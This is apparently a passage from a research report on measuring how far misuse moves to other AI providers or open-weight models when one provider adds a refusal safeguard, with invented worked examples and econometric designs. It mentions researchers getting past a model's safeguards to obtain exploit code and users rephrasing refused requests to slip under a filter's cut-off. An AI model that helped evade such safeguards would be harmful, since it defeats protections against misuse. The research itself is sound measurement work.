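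The closest evidence on how content restrictions affect switching comes from role-play, in which a model takes on a character in a story or conversation. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that role-play made up more than half of all use of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that open-weight models attract role-play partly because their content filters are lighter.

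Filters may not be the main reason, though. Role-play doesn't need the most capable models, so customers may have chosen cheaper ones. A researcher could test this by comparing role-play with translation, which also needs little capability but should rarely trigger a filter. Most role-play also isn't misuse. Aubakirova and colleagues classified only a small sample of requests from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People with something to hide would be less likely to agree, and people who run models on their own machines don't appear in the data.

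How much capability a task needs should also affect where refused users go. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in programming, an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about 20, other things being equal. In trivia it multiplies the share by less than two, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Writing a scam message is probably closer to trivia than to programming, so a refused scammer has many adequate alternatives, including free ones. Someone attempting a sophisticated cyberattack has fewer, and most of the best ones belong to providers with their own safeguards.

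Events that force customers to leave a model would be a better guide than price changes. Developers regularly retire old models, but Zhang and colleagues find that they typically announce this after 11 months, when the model has about a fortieth of its peak market share. The customers who remain by then are probably the slowest to switch. Outages and bans affect models while they are still popular, but no one appears to have published an estimate of where users went after one, apart from the imprecise test of whether Italian programmers moved to GitHub Copilot.

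## A test across AI providers: what it would estimate

Market data show which models customers treat as substitutes, but estimating a displacement rate for misuse requires observing what happens when a provider introduces a safeguard. No one appears to have published such a test. Researchers who study taxes, wages and policing have already developed most of the methods it would need. Applying them to AI providers mainly requires deciding what to count and finding a comparison group that the safeguard doesn't affect.

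### Setting up the test

Lee and colleagues used stores and cities as their units instead of shoppers, because a shopper can move between taxed and untaxed places and so has no fixed treatment. AI users can switch providers even more easily, and many have accounts with several. The simplest unit is therefore a provider's service, observed monthly. Open-weight models on private machines are another unit, although nobody keeps records of their use.

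The treatment is A's safeguard, starting on the day A turns it on. It should be a single measure, because if A begins refusing scam scripts in April and banning accounts in May, the results from May onward will combine the effects of both.

The outcome is the number of harmful requests a service fulfills in a month. All services have to use the same definition of "harmful", ideally by running one classifier over all their records. The count also has to exclude legitimate work, such as the attack analysis that Hugging Face's staff moved to an open-weight model after hosted ones refused it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, notes that Hugging Face later recommended keeping a vetted model in-house for work that hosted models refuse. If security teams follow this advice, open-weight models will handle more hacking-related requests even if crime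 stays the same.

A researcher can define exposure as the Philadelphia study does, with shared users in place of a shared border. A has the safeguard, and its users can reach services without it. B and the open-weight models, C, have no safeguard but can receive users A refuses. A service that A's users never turn to is unaffected. This yes-or-no measure treats a rival that shares 5% of A's users the same as one that shares 60%, so a researcher who knows the percentage of shared users should use that instead.

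### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the safeguard, A serves 400 harmful requests a month, B serves 300 and C serves 200. Each figure would rise by 20 even without any change in policy. A's safeguard then prevents 300 requests at A. Of these, 120 move to B, 90 to C, and 90 stop.

| Service | Before | After, without the safeguard | After, with the safeguard | Effect |
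|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 420 | 120 | −300 |
| B | 300 | 320 | 440 | +120 |
| C | 200 | 220 | 310 | +90 |
| Total | 900 | 960 | 870 | −90 |

The own effect is −300 and the net effect is −90. Misuse fell by 280 at A and rose by 140 at B, so a difference-in-differences estimate with B as the control group gives −420. That would mean the safeguard had eliminated all the misuse A would otherwise have had, but A is still serving 120 harmful requests a month.

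The error follows from what each change contains:

change at A = trend + own effect = 20 − 300 = −280

change at B = trend + bypass effect at B = 20 + 120 = +140

naive estimate = change at A − change at B = own effect − bypass effect at B = −300 − 120 = −420

The trend cancels because it is the same at both providers, but the bypass effect does not cancel. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove that this identity holds whatever form the interference takes, provided there are parallel trends, a single version of the treatment, and no change in behaviour before the treatment starts.

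The naive estimate can't be split into its two parts without more information. Each row below would produce the same −420:

| Own effect at A | Bypass effect at B | Net effect across A and B | Share of prevented misuse that moved to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −420 | 0 | −420 | 0% |
| −300 | +120 | −180 | 40% |
| −210 | +210 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the safeguard reduced harmful requests across both providers by 420 a month, and in the last row it didn't reduce them at all. Mealli and Viviens show that knowing the direction of the spillover sets a limit on the own effect, which here is the safeguard's effect on misuse at A. If the safeguard can't reduce misuse at B, it prevented at most 420 requests a month at A. If we also assume that B gained no more than A lost, it prevented at least 210. Even with both assumptions, the displacement rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

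Mealli and Viviens use David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage to illustrate the problem. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Average employment at fast-food restaurants then rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, giving an estimated effect of 2.75. Most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, the control state. If Pennsylvanians had crossed the border for better pay, New Jersey's policy could have caused part of that fall.

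An unaffected comparison market solves the problem in the worked example. Suppose that misuse in market D rises from 250 to 270, and that nobody refused by A goes there. Subtracting D's rise of 20 from the changes at A and B gives effects of −300 at A and +120 at B. These are totals, whereas the Philadelphia study averaged the corresponding effects over stores, as the ATT and ATN.

The true displacement rate is 70%, because 210 of the 300 prevented requests reappeared at B or C. A researcher who can't observe C will find only the 120 at B and report 40%. The net effect will then appear to be −180, twice the true reduction. The 120 would also be easy to miss if they went to twelve providers instead of one, because each would gain only ten.

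### Why providers do not form separate groups

Market D is a valid comparison only if refused users stay out of it. This assumption is called partial interference, meaning that units affect each other within groups but not between them. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, trace the idea to Michael Sobel. They credit Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran (2008) with formally defining the effects that can be estimated under it, and with an experiment that assigns treatment in two stages.

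Vaccination is a convenient illustration. Suppose that researchers choose some villages at random and vaccinate half the children in each, while other villages get no vaccine. Children catch the disease only within their own village. The researchers can then make four comparisons:

- The direct effect compares vaccinated and unvaccinated children in the same villages.
- The indirect effect compares unvaccinated children in the half-vaccinated villages with children in the villages without vaccine.
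- The total effect compares vaccinated children with children in the villages without vaccine.
- The overall effect compares everyone in the half-vaccinated villages with everyone in the others.

For AI, providers correspond to children and markets to villages. Comparing A with B is like comparing two children in the same village, so the naive −420 corresponds to the direct effect. The bypass effect of +120 corresponds to the indirect effect. Their sum, −300, is the total effect, which is A's own effect. The overall effect is the net effect divided by the number of services, or −30 per service across A, B and C.

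Just as the vaccine study needs villages without vaccine, the AI study needs a market that A's safeguard doesn't reach. Anyone who can open an account with A can usually open one with B, so general-purpose chatbots available in the same place belong to one group, and A's safeguard affects all of them. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) similarly avoids assuming partial interference because effects that spread through markets may cross the boundaries between groups.

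Celli and colleagues show that if a policy affects every unit, comparisons between units can't recover the own, bypass or net effect. Comparisons also fail if some units are untouched but the researcher can't identify them. In a simulation using a map of American counties, a policy's effects spread between counties that share a border, but the researcher classified counties by the distance between their centres. As a result, some affected counties contaminated the comparison group. An AI researcher could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a small provider is too obscure for refused users to find.

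### Countries, languages, tasks and users as groups

A researcher can instead look for a boundary that requests rarely cross, most obviously a national border. Provider A might turn on its filter in Spain in April and in Portugal in September. Each country has its own users of A, B and C, so the researcher can compare each service in Spain with the same service in Portugal.

Two things could undermine this comparison. A Spaniard using a VPN may look like a Portuguese user, so a harmful request from Spain would be counted in Portugal. And if the Spanish filter leads someone to publish an altered open-weight model, people in Portugal can download it the same day. Misuse would then rise in Portugal because of the Spanish filter, and subtracting that rise would make the filter look more effective than it was.

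Languages are less suitable as comparison groups. If a filter works in English before it works in Italian, a refused English request may reappear in Italian at the same provider, because many people speak more than one language and the models themselves can translate. The Italian comparison group would then be one of the main places misuse moves to.

Comparing types of task avoids some of these difficulties. If a safeguard covers scam scripts but not abusive messages, for example, a researcher could compare the two at every provider in the same country and month. The design works best if different people make the two types of request. It works better for refusals than for bans, because a banned scammer takes all their requests elsewhere, including any for abusive messages. Even a refused scammer may start using B for everything once they have an account there. Misuse of the comparison type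 would then fall at A and rise at B, so the researcher would underestimate both the safeguard's effect on scam requests at A and its effect on those at B.

Grouping by user fits displacement most closely. Each group is one person and all the models they use. What someone asks B for may depend on whether A refused them, but usually not on whether A refused a stranger. Moving to B is then part of the outcome, not a change in the person's treatment, so Lee and colleagues' objection to using people as units no longer applies.

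This assumption fails when people act together. A forum member may recommend a model without safeguards to thousands of others, and a criminal group may share accounts. Volunteers have also copied Civitai's models to new hosts. Getting the data is a larger obstacle, because each provider sees only what people do on its own service. A researcher would need several providers to match user accounts across their services, or a panel of people who agree to have their devices tracked, like the one used to study adult websites.

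### Forecasting instead of comparing

Celli and colleagues propose another approach for cases where the policy affects every group. The researcher trains a forecasting model on data from before the policy, predicts each unit's outcome without the policy, and subtracts that prediction from the actual outcome. In the worked example, an accurate model would predict 420, 320 and 220 requests. Subtracting these from the actual 120, 440 and 310 would give the correct effects of −300, +120 and +90.

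The researcher doesn't need to know which services gained users, because the method forecasts all of them in the same way. Celli and colleagues apply it to car theft in Buenos Aires, where police began guarding some blocks after a bombing in 1994. Thieves might have moved to nearby blocks or avoided those too, so it was hard to tell which blocks were unaffected.

The forecast has to be accurate, though, and misuse has to keep following its earlier pattern apart from the policy's effect. Mealli and Viviens suggest setting a range for the unknown trend and calculating the possible effects within it. Suppose a researcher has exact counts for A, B and C but knows only that each trend lay between −40 and +40. The own effect could then be between −320 and −240, and the two bypass effects could total between +170 and +330. The displacement rate would be between 53% and 138%, so the researcher couldn't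 say whether the safeguard had reduced or increased total misuse.

Forecasts are most useful over short periods, before other changes make the old pattern irrelevant. They can't replace missing records, so without a count for C, even a perfect forecast for A and B would give a net effect of −180.

### Four feasible designs

No one appears to have applied any of these four designs to AI refusals. Researchers have developed staggered-rollout and synthetic-control methods for other policies with spillovers. The randomized and threshold designs are proposals that adapt general methods to this problem.

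| Design | What it estimates | Data needed | Main ethical limit | What the precision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout by country | Own, bypass and net effects in the countries that go first | Regular counts for every service, by country | Some countries wait longer for protection | Number of countries |
| Synthetic control allowing spillovers | Own effect and each bypass effect | Long series for A, its rivals and an unaffected service | Privacy of shared misuse records | Number of earlier periods |
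| Randomized refusal | Displacement of borderline requests | The same users' later requests at every service | The control group gets an answer | Number of users |
| Comparison around a threshold | Displacement of requests close to the filter's cut-off | Filter scores and the same users' later requests | Privacy of linked records | Number of users near the cut-off |

### Staggered rollout

Providers often adopt similar safeguards at different times. Mealli and Viviens note that their identity still applies when those that haven't yet adopted one are used as controls. If A adopts in April and B in September, B receives A's refused users over the summer, so comparing the two in those months gives −420 again. Mealli and Viviens cite a similar concern in research on American universities that began admitting women at different times, since the later ones may already have been responding to the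 earlier ones.

Introducing one provider's safeguard in different countries at different times is more promising. A would choose the order at random, and the researcher would compare total misuse in countries that have the safeguard with total misuse in those that don't have it yet. This would show the net effect, provided that the totals include open-weight use. The last baseline month should come before users learn of the change, because they might look for another provider before it takes effect.

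The ethical problem is that people in the later countries go unprotected for longer. This is easier to justify if A can't launch everywhere at once, because it then has to pick some order and a random one is no worse than the alternatives. But A couldn't justify delaying a finished safeguard against mass-casualty weapons just to improve an estimate.

The reliability of statistical inference depends on how many countries receive the safeguard. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a policy with no effect, using 100 untreated units and one treated unit. A standard test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. The regression fits the single treated unit perfectly, so the test treats it as if it had no random variation. With five treated units, the false-alarm rate was still 15%.

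Researchers with only one treated unit have to estimate its normal variation either from the untreated units, assuming that these vary in a similar way, or from the treated unit's own past, assuming that its variation hasn't changed. The market has few large providers and they differ greatly in size, so a study that compares providers will probably have to rely on the treated provider's own past. Researchers studying a rollout across thirty countries would have more options.

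A rollout can also show how displacement changes as more providers adopt a safeguard. *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026) considers a model in which the spillover is proportional to the expected number of treated neighbours. For AI, this would mean that two similar adopting providers displace twice as many requests to B as one does. That might hold at first, but as more providers adopt the safeguard, refused users have fewer alternatives, so each remaining unguarded service would receive a larger share of their requests.

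The method that Lee and colleagues used to estimate the effect of a region-wide soda tax doesn't work here either. They assumed that shoppers who had left Philadelphia to avoid its tax would return and pay it if the suburbs had one too. But a refused user who returns to A would be refused again. In the worked example, if B had the same safeguard, the 120 requests that moved to B would have to stop or move to C. If they split evenly between the two, as the other 180 did, C would receive 150 of A's 300 prevented requests and 150 would stop. The displacement rate for A's safeguard would fall from 70% to 50%.

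### Synthetic control allowing spillovers

An ordinary synthetic control predicts what A's misuse would have been from a weighted average of other services. If any of those services receive A's users, the prediction is too high. With weights of 0.5 on B, 0.3 on C and 0.2 on an unaffected service, it is too high by 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 90 = 87, so the estimated own effect is −387 instead of −300.

*Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2019) corrects this by estimating all the effects together. The researcher first uses data from before the policy to build a synthetic control for every unit, including the untreated ones. After the policy, the gap between a unit's actual and predicted outcomes combines the effect on that unit with the effects on the units used to predict it. The researcher specifies which units may be affected, then finds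 the effects that best explain all the gaps.

Suppose there are only three services, A, B and an unaffected D, and each one's prediction gives equal weight to the other two. Let a be the effect on A and b the effect on B. After the safeguard, misuse is 360 below the prediction at A and 270 above it at B:

a − 0.5b = −360

b − 0.5a = 270

The solution is a = −300 and b = +120, which are the correct effects. The calculation assumes that D is unaffected. If D had gained 30 requests from A, the same method would give −330 and +90, and with only three services nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Cao and Dowd provide a test for such errors, but it can't detect them without more unaffected services. They also warn that passing the test doesn't prove that the researcher chose the unaffected services correctly.

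Cao and Dowd tried the method on California's 1989 cigarette tax. An earlier study had excluded 12 states because of possible spillovers or policies of their own, leaving 38 as possible controls. Cao and Dowd still found evidence of spillovers among those 38 in most years after the tax. For the first four years, they estimated a smaller effect of the tax than the earlier study had, possibly because that study gave a large weight to Nevada, where Californians may have gone to buy cigarettes.

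The method helps most when the unaffected units don't resemble the treated one, which is likely for AI because a service that none of A's users would consider is probably quite different from A. In a simulation with 37 unaffected units and a true effect of 5, the typical error of Cao and Dowd's method rose only from about 1.2 to 1.5 as those units became less similar to the treated one, while the typical error from using only the unaffected units rose from 1.1 to 3.8.

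That simulation had 50 periods before the treatment. Fifty months is over four years, longer than many AI services have existed, so a study would need weekly counts. The significance test compares the gap after the safeguard with the gaps in earlier periods. With only 12 earlier months, the p-value would be about 1/13, or 0.08, even if the gap after the safeguard were the largest of all 13. The design doesn't withhold protection from anyone, but B has to share its counts, including figures that might embarrass it.

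### Randomized refusal

Random assignment would remove the need to assume parallel trends. A can't randomly answer clearly harmful requests, because the control group would receive the help. It could randomize borderline requests that its policy lets it either answer or refuse, such as a request for a stern debt-collection letter, which could be legitimate or used to harass someone.

A should assign users instead of individual requests, so that the same person doesn't get a refusal one day and an answer the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users in each group make one borderline request:

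| | Served by A | Served by B |
|---|---|---|
| Users whom A answers | 1,000 | 50 |
| Users whom A refuses | 200, after rephrasing | 290 |
| Difference | −800 | +240 |

The refusal prevented 800 requests from succeeding at A and added 240 at B, so the displacement rate, excluding open-weight models, is 30%. The 50 requests at B from users whom A answered reflect multi-homing. Without a control group, a researcher would count them as displacement.

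The estimate would be too low if refused users told users in the control group about B. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that such spillovers push the estimate towards zero when they have the same sign as the direct effect. If 40 of the control group's 50 requests at B resulted from this, the true rise among refused users would be 280, or 35% of the 800.

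A two-stage experiment could detect the contamination. A would run the experiment in some randomly chosen countries but not in others. If users whom A answers turn to B more often in the experimental countries than in the others, refused users are probably influencing them. According to *Interference and Spillover Effects*, a textbook chapter, designs of this kind have made it routine to estimate spillovers.

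With thousands of users, the estimate can be precise despite the small number of providers. But it applies only to A's users and to borderline requests, and someone who wants a stern letter may give up sooner than a professional scammer. The experiment would also mean refusing some people with legitimate needs, so it would need to be short and independently reviewed.

For clearly harmful requests, A could refuse everyone and randomize the type of refusal. One group might get a bare refusal, while the other gets an explanation or an offer of lawful help. The experiment would show which type of refusal leads fewer people to turn to B. It couldn't give a displacement rate, because that requires a comparison group whose requests A answers.

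### Comparison around a filter's threshold

Some filters give each request a score and block those above a cut-off, say 0.80. Requests scoring 0.79 and 0.81 should be almost equally harmful, but A answers the first and refuses the second. If the share of users who then go to B jumps at 0.80, the refusal is the likely cause. This is a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose 5% of users just below the cut-off make a similar request to B within a week, compared with 21% of those just above it. The refusal then increased the share of users who turned to B by 16 percentage points. If it also reduced the share who got what they wanted from A by 80 points, from 100% to 20%, the displacement rate to B is 16/80, or 20%.

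When people rephrase requests that A refused, their later attempts may score just below the cut-off. The users on that side would then include the most persistent of those A had refused. Using each person's first score avoids this, provided they haven't already learned where the cut-off is. Nothing else should change at 0.80. If a high score also triggers an account review, the jump will reflect both the refusal and the review.

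This design needs no experiment, and A treats everyone as it normally would. A can estimate from its own logs how many users rephrase and how many leave. To learn where users went after leaving, A and B would have to match their users, perhaps through an independent body that reports only totals. Even then, the estimate would cover only requests close to the cut-off, and it would miss open-weight use without a panel.

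OpenAI's condition about overall risk concerns severe harm, about which these designs are least informative. The randomized and threshold designs measure displacement among people whose requests a provider might reasonably have answered. The two designs that use total counts include the most dangerous requests, but a few people capable of mass harm would not visibly change a count of thousands.

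## Which assumptions about user switching fail

All four designs depend on assumptions about what refused users do, and at least one of these assumptions fails in each of the earlier cases. Most of these failures make displacement look smaller than it is, though some can bias the estimate in either direction. The worked example shows how large the errors can be. A's safeguard prevents 300 harmful requests a month, of which 120 move to provider B, 90 move to open-weight models (C) and 90 stop. The displacement rate is therefore 70%, and the net effect is −90 harmful requests a month.

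### How far refused users go

Studies of bypass often assume that people switch only to nearby alternatives. This was roughly true of soda in Philadelphia, although including stores a little beyond the border area raised the estimated displacement rate from about 24% to 32%. The assumption fails for deepfake models, which can reappear on any host, and for hackers, who can switch from an American chatbot to a Chinese open-weight model. Counting only the closest rivals misses some displaced requests and makes the estimated displacement rate too low.

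The fix is to start with as many alternatives as the data allow. Brown and colleagues could do this because their records covered obscure adult websites as well as the largest ones. Most AI researchers won't have data that broad. They could instead rank services by how many users each shares with A, but this would miss people who turn to an open-weight model for the first time after a refusal.

Designs that compare services or places also need a comparison group that refused users don't reach. Baltimore was that group for the soda tax, as were states where Pornhub remained available for the age-verification laws. Civitai had no such group, because one similar host received copies of its models and another introduced its own restrictions.

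If refused users do reach the comparison group, its misuse rises by more than the underlying trend. Subtracting that rise makes the own effect look too large and the bypass effects too small. In the worked example, misuse rose by 20 in comparison market D. Suppose that d of those 20 requests came from users whom A had refused, so that the true trend was only 20 − d in every market:

own effect = −280 − (20 − d) = −300 + d

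total bypass effect = [140 − (20 − d)] + [110 − (20 − d)] + d = 210 + 3d

| Requests D gained from A (d) | Own effect | Total bypass effect | Net effect | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | +210 | −90 | 70% |
| 10 | −290 | +240 | −50 | 83% |
| 20 | −280 | +270 | −10 | 96% |

If D had gained about 23 requests, the safeguard would not have reduced total misuse. Such a small leak matters because the same error affects the estimates for A, B and C, and D's own gain adds to it. Several comparison markets can help if refused users are unlikely to reach all of them equally. A researcher should also report how large a leak would overturn the conclusion.

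### When the exposure mapping is wrong

Researchers must decide which services refused users can reach, as part of choosing an exposure mapping. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) explains that the data can identify the effects only if researchers restrict the mapping or assume a particular mathematical form for the effects.

The mapping a researcher chooses may still be wrong. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) notes that researchers often choose a mapping because it is simple rather than because it reflects how interference works. They can be wrong about which units affect each other, for example by leaving out open-weight models, or about how the effects combine, for example by assuming that they simply add up.

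A wrong exposure mapping doesn't always make an estimate meaningless. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, points out that researchers usually use a mapping both to define the comparison of interest and to assume that nothing else about the treatments matters. They can keep the definition without making the assumption. Suppose the exposure is "one of B's rivals has a safeguard". B's misuse may depend on which rival has it, but we can still average over the possible rivals. Sävje defines the effect of an exposure as a difference between such averages.

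*Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) works out which average effect researchers estimate when they use an approximate mapping, but it doesn't claim that every wrong mapping is informative about the policy. In a large randomized experiment, the usual estimates approach this average effect if the units' errors are only weakly related to each other. AI providers probably don't meet that condition, because a researcher who overlooks open-weight models makes the same mistake about every provider, so the errors don't cancel out. There are also few providers, and nobody assigns safeguards to them at random.

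Sensitivity analysis asks how much a conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong by a given amount. Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings*, apply it to the mapping. For each unit, the assumed mapping gives a probability of having a particular level of exposure, and the true mapping would give another. The researcher sets limits on how far apart these can be:

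b⁻ ≤ (probability under the true mapping) / (probability under the assumed mapping) ≤ b⁺

If both limits are 1, the mapping is correct and the method gives a single estimate. As the limits move apart, the method instead gives the narrowest range consistent with the data and the limits. With no limits, the range covers every possible outcome.

Schröder and colleagues work out the limits for three common mistakes, each of which could occur in a study of AI providers:

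- The researcher gives every neighbouring unit equal weight, although some matter more. For example, a safeguard at a large chatbot probably sends B more users than the same safeguard at a small one.
- The researcher uses the wrong threshold. They may count B as exposed once half of its rivals have a safeguard, when 40% is already enough to affect it.
- The researcher assumes that only direct neighbours matter. In fact, users whom A refuses may try B, meet another refusal there and go on to C.

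The researchers tested the method on simulated networks of 1,000 and 6,000 units. The ranges contained the true effect when the researchers allowed for an error at least as large as the real one, but not always when they allowed for only half the real error. For the mistake about direct neighbours, the range for the effect of a unit's own treatment averaged about 9% of the width of the full range of outcomes and never included zero.

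The method requires a complete map of who is connected to whom and a judgement about how wrong the mapping might be, so it suits large networks of users better than a handful of providers. To compare providers, a researcher could repeat the estimate under each plausible mapping, as in the table above for different leaks into market D.

Overestimating how far interference reaches is usually safer than underestimating it. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) shows that an estimate that allows for more distant spillovers than occur can still be unbiased, though it is less precise because it uses fewer of the available units. Hettinger and colleagues accepted a similar loss of precision when they dropped 138 stores that the tax might have affected. An AI researcher who excluded every service that users might try after a refusal could have none left for comparison.

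### What users did before the safeguard

People don't always use one provider until it refuses them. About half of the firms on Microsoft's Azure used more than one model in a given month, and some attackers use several companies' models. Half of all viewing time on the adult websites was already on sites that never restricted access, although this total doesn't show how many people used both restricted and unrestricted sites.

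Prior use of several providers can bias the displacement rate in either direction. Counting every request that refused users send to B makes the rate too high, because some of those requests would have gone there anyway. Counting only requests from newly opened accounts makes it too low. For example, if 80 of the 120 displaced requests at B come from people who already had accounts there, this method would find only the other 40 and give a rate of (40 + 90) / 300, or 43%. Comparing each person's use of B before and after the refusal would correct the bias, but this requires linked records.

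Difference-in-differences also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour before the safeguard starts. This assumption failed when Civitai gave notice and users rushed to save models, which would make displacement look smaller than it was.

Leaving early affects the estimates differently from stockpiling. Suppose 30 requests a month move from A to B before the last baseline month. The estimated own effect shrinks from −300 to −270 and the bypass effect at B from +120 to +90. The displacement rate falls only slightly, from 70% to 67%, and the net effect remains −90 because the early move didn't change total misuse. Pharmacy sales in Philadelphia dipped shortly before the tax began, which hints at the same pattern.

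An earlier baseline can correct for both kinds of anticipation, and a restriction that starts suddenly avoids the problem. Italy's ban came with little warning, and Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without any. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

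The suspension of Fable 5 would be a poor test of displacement, even though nobody could have prepared for it. The model had been available for only three days, which is too short for a baseline. The suspension also affected every user, not only those making harmful requests, and many of them probably moved to an older Claude model instead of another company's.

### Harmful requests that nobody sees

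An estimated displacement rate includes a request that moves to another model only if someone records it there. The soda study nearly met this condition, but it didn't record sales in New Jersey. The cyber and deepfake cases fall far short of the condition because private use of open-weight models goes unrecorded, which makes the estimated displacement rate too low.

Even without those records, a researcher can calculate bounds. In the worked example, A's records show that its safeguard prevented 300 requests, and B's show a gain of 120. The other 180 either stopped or moved to open-weight models. If they all stopped, the displacement rate has its lowest possible value, and if they all moved, it has its highest:

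lowest rate = 120 / 300 = 40%

highest rate = (120 + 180) / 300 = 100%

The net effect is therefore between −180 and zero. The true rate of 70% is in the middle of the bounds, but no one could tell that from A's or B's records.

The bounds assume that the safeguard does not reduce misuse of open-weight models and that each prevented request reappears at most once. Without the second assumption, the displacement rate has no upper bound.

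Narrowing the range between 40% and 100% would take evidence about the missing 180 requests, because more data from A and B would only make the figures of 300 and 120 more precise. If a panel of users showed that at least a quarter of the missing requests stopped and at least a quarter moved to open-weight models, the range would narrow to between 55% and 85%. Even a panel would leave some doubt, however, because people who agree to let researchers monitor them may be less likely to misuse a model.

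### Differences between users and between requests

In every case, some users were more likely to switch than others, so a single displacement rate would not describe them all. Hettinger and colleagues divided the border pharmacies by how many Philadelphia shoppers and displaced sales were likely to reach them. They found that sales rose by 56% at the pharmacies likely to receive more and by 27% at those likely to receive fewer. The 56% estimate comes from only ten pharmacies, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

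The timing of displacement also varies. Both the fall in soda sales at Philadelphia supermarkets and the rise at border supermarkets were larger in summer than in winter. Multiplying the seasonal averages by the number of stores gives a displacement rate between 21% and 25% in every season, so a short study would have found about the same rate as a full-year study. After Pornhub removed videos, however, most of the gains at other sites built up over several months, so a short study would have found a different rate from a longer one.

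Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on which users the researcher observes. Estimates from casual users will usually be too low for determined ones. Suppose a safeguard prevents 300 requests, 10 of them from people planning serious crimes. All 10 of those requests move to another model, as do 200 of the other 290. The average switching rate is 70%, but the safeguard has stopped none of the most dangerous requests. Researchers can correct this by estimating a separate rate for each type of user, where the data allow it.

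Counting requests also treats each one as equally harmful wherever a model answers it. This fails in the cyber case, where the open-weight models are weaker than the leading closed ones. Weighting the requests by harm corrects for the difference. If a request does half as much harm on C as on A or B, then:

harm-weighted net effect = −300 + 120 × 1 + 90 × 0.5 = −135

The safeguard prevents as much harm as stopping 135 requests at A would, rather than the 90 that a simple count gives. The weights also help when nobody can observe C. If between zero and 180 requests move there, the harm-weighted net effect is between −180 and −90, so the safeguard reduces harm even if every prevented request reappears somewhere.

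That conclusion depends on the weight, which varies by task. The US government imposed its controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass had exposed nothing special. But if the result is right, this task would do as much harm on another model as on Fable 5, so the weight should be 1. A long attack on a well-defended network would have a lower weight.

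The weight could also exceed 1 if an unguarded model gives more dangerous help than A would have. In the worked example, a weight of 2 for C would bring the harm-weighted net effect to zero. Testing different models on the same harmful tasks can provide some of the weights, although success in a test isn't the same as harm to a victim.

Researchers who count requests also assume that each task stays within one model. When people split a task between models, the count can be too high or too low unless researchers can follow the whole task.

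### How other suppliers respond

The worked example assumes that B keeps its policy fixed. The corresponding assumption failed in the deepfake case when Tensor.Art restricted similar models under pressure from payment processors. Brown and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because their data end in 2024, when XVideos and XNXX still faced little legal scrutiny. Florida and other states have since sued the two sites for not complying with the age-verification laws, so a later study would have to account for any restrictions that follow.

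Suppose B copies A's safeguard and therefore serves 40 fewer requests than it otherwise would have. B's apparent gain falls from 120 to 80, which lowers the estimated displacement rate from 70% to 57% and changes the apparent net effect from −90 to −130.

Whether −130 is wrong depends on why B acted. If B copied A, then A's decision caused the extra reduction, and a government deciding whether to encourage safeguards would want to include it. If payment processors pressed both companies to act, B would have introduced its safeguard anyway, and attributing the extra reduction to A would be a mistake.

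A could also deter misuse at B. If A bans accounts and reports some of the users to the police, people who misuse B's model may stop out of fear. If this prevents 40 requests at B, the figures are again 57% and −130. The net effect of −130 is correct, but 57% understates the share of requests prevented at A that moved elsewhere, because B's total combines arrivals from A with the loss of some of B's own users. Linked user records could separate the two effects.

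Rivals may also weaken their safeguards, as OpenAI's framework sometimes allows, which would make displacement look higher than it is. Anthropic is drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Under the current proposal, a bypass scores lower if other available tools, including weaker models, already provide the same capability, so a new release by one company could change how urgently another repairs its safeguards.

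Researchers can handle some responses from rival providers by recording the date of each policy change and ending the study before the first one, but the study will be short if companies respond quickly. Researchers can instead treat each combination of policies as a separate exposure, but each combination may occur only once.

The supply of unguarded models may also grow because people want what other models refuse, as when volunteers copied Civitai's banned models to new hosts. A study that ends after a few weeks would underestimate displacement because it would miss users who switch only once a convenient alternative appears. New models may also attract people whom A never refused, which would raise total misuse but would not strictly be displacement.

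New unguarded models can appear for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues found a sharp rise in deepfake models in August 2024, nine months before Civitai's ban. They link it to the release that month of Flux, a new general image model. On Civitai, 80% of the celebrity models were tagged as a type of small add-on file that takes little time, computing power or expertise to make. If Civitai had introduced its ban that August, anyone simply comparing the numbers before and after would have attributed to the ban models that Flux made possible.

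A researcher could check for this by comparing growth in models that serve the refused requests with growth in similar models for other purposes. They could also track the few general models on which most of the others depend. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models and found that one, Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the search results for adult models on Civitai and a site that archives its models. When supply is this concentrated, one developer's next release could change the displacement rate more than a change in refused users' behavior would.

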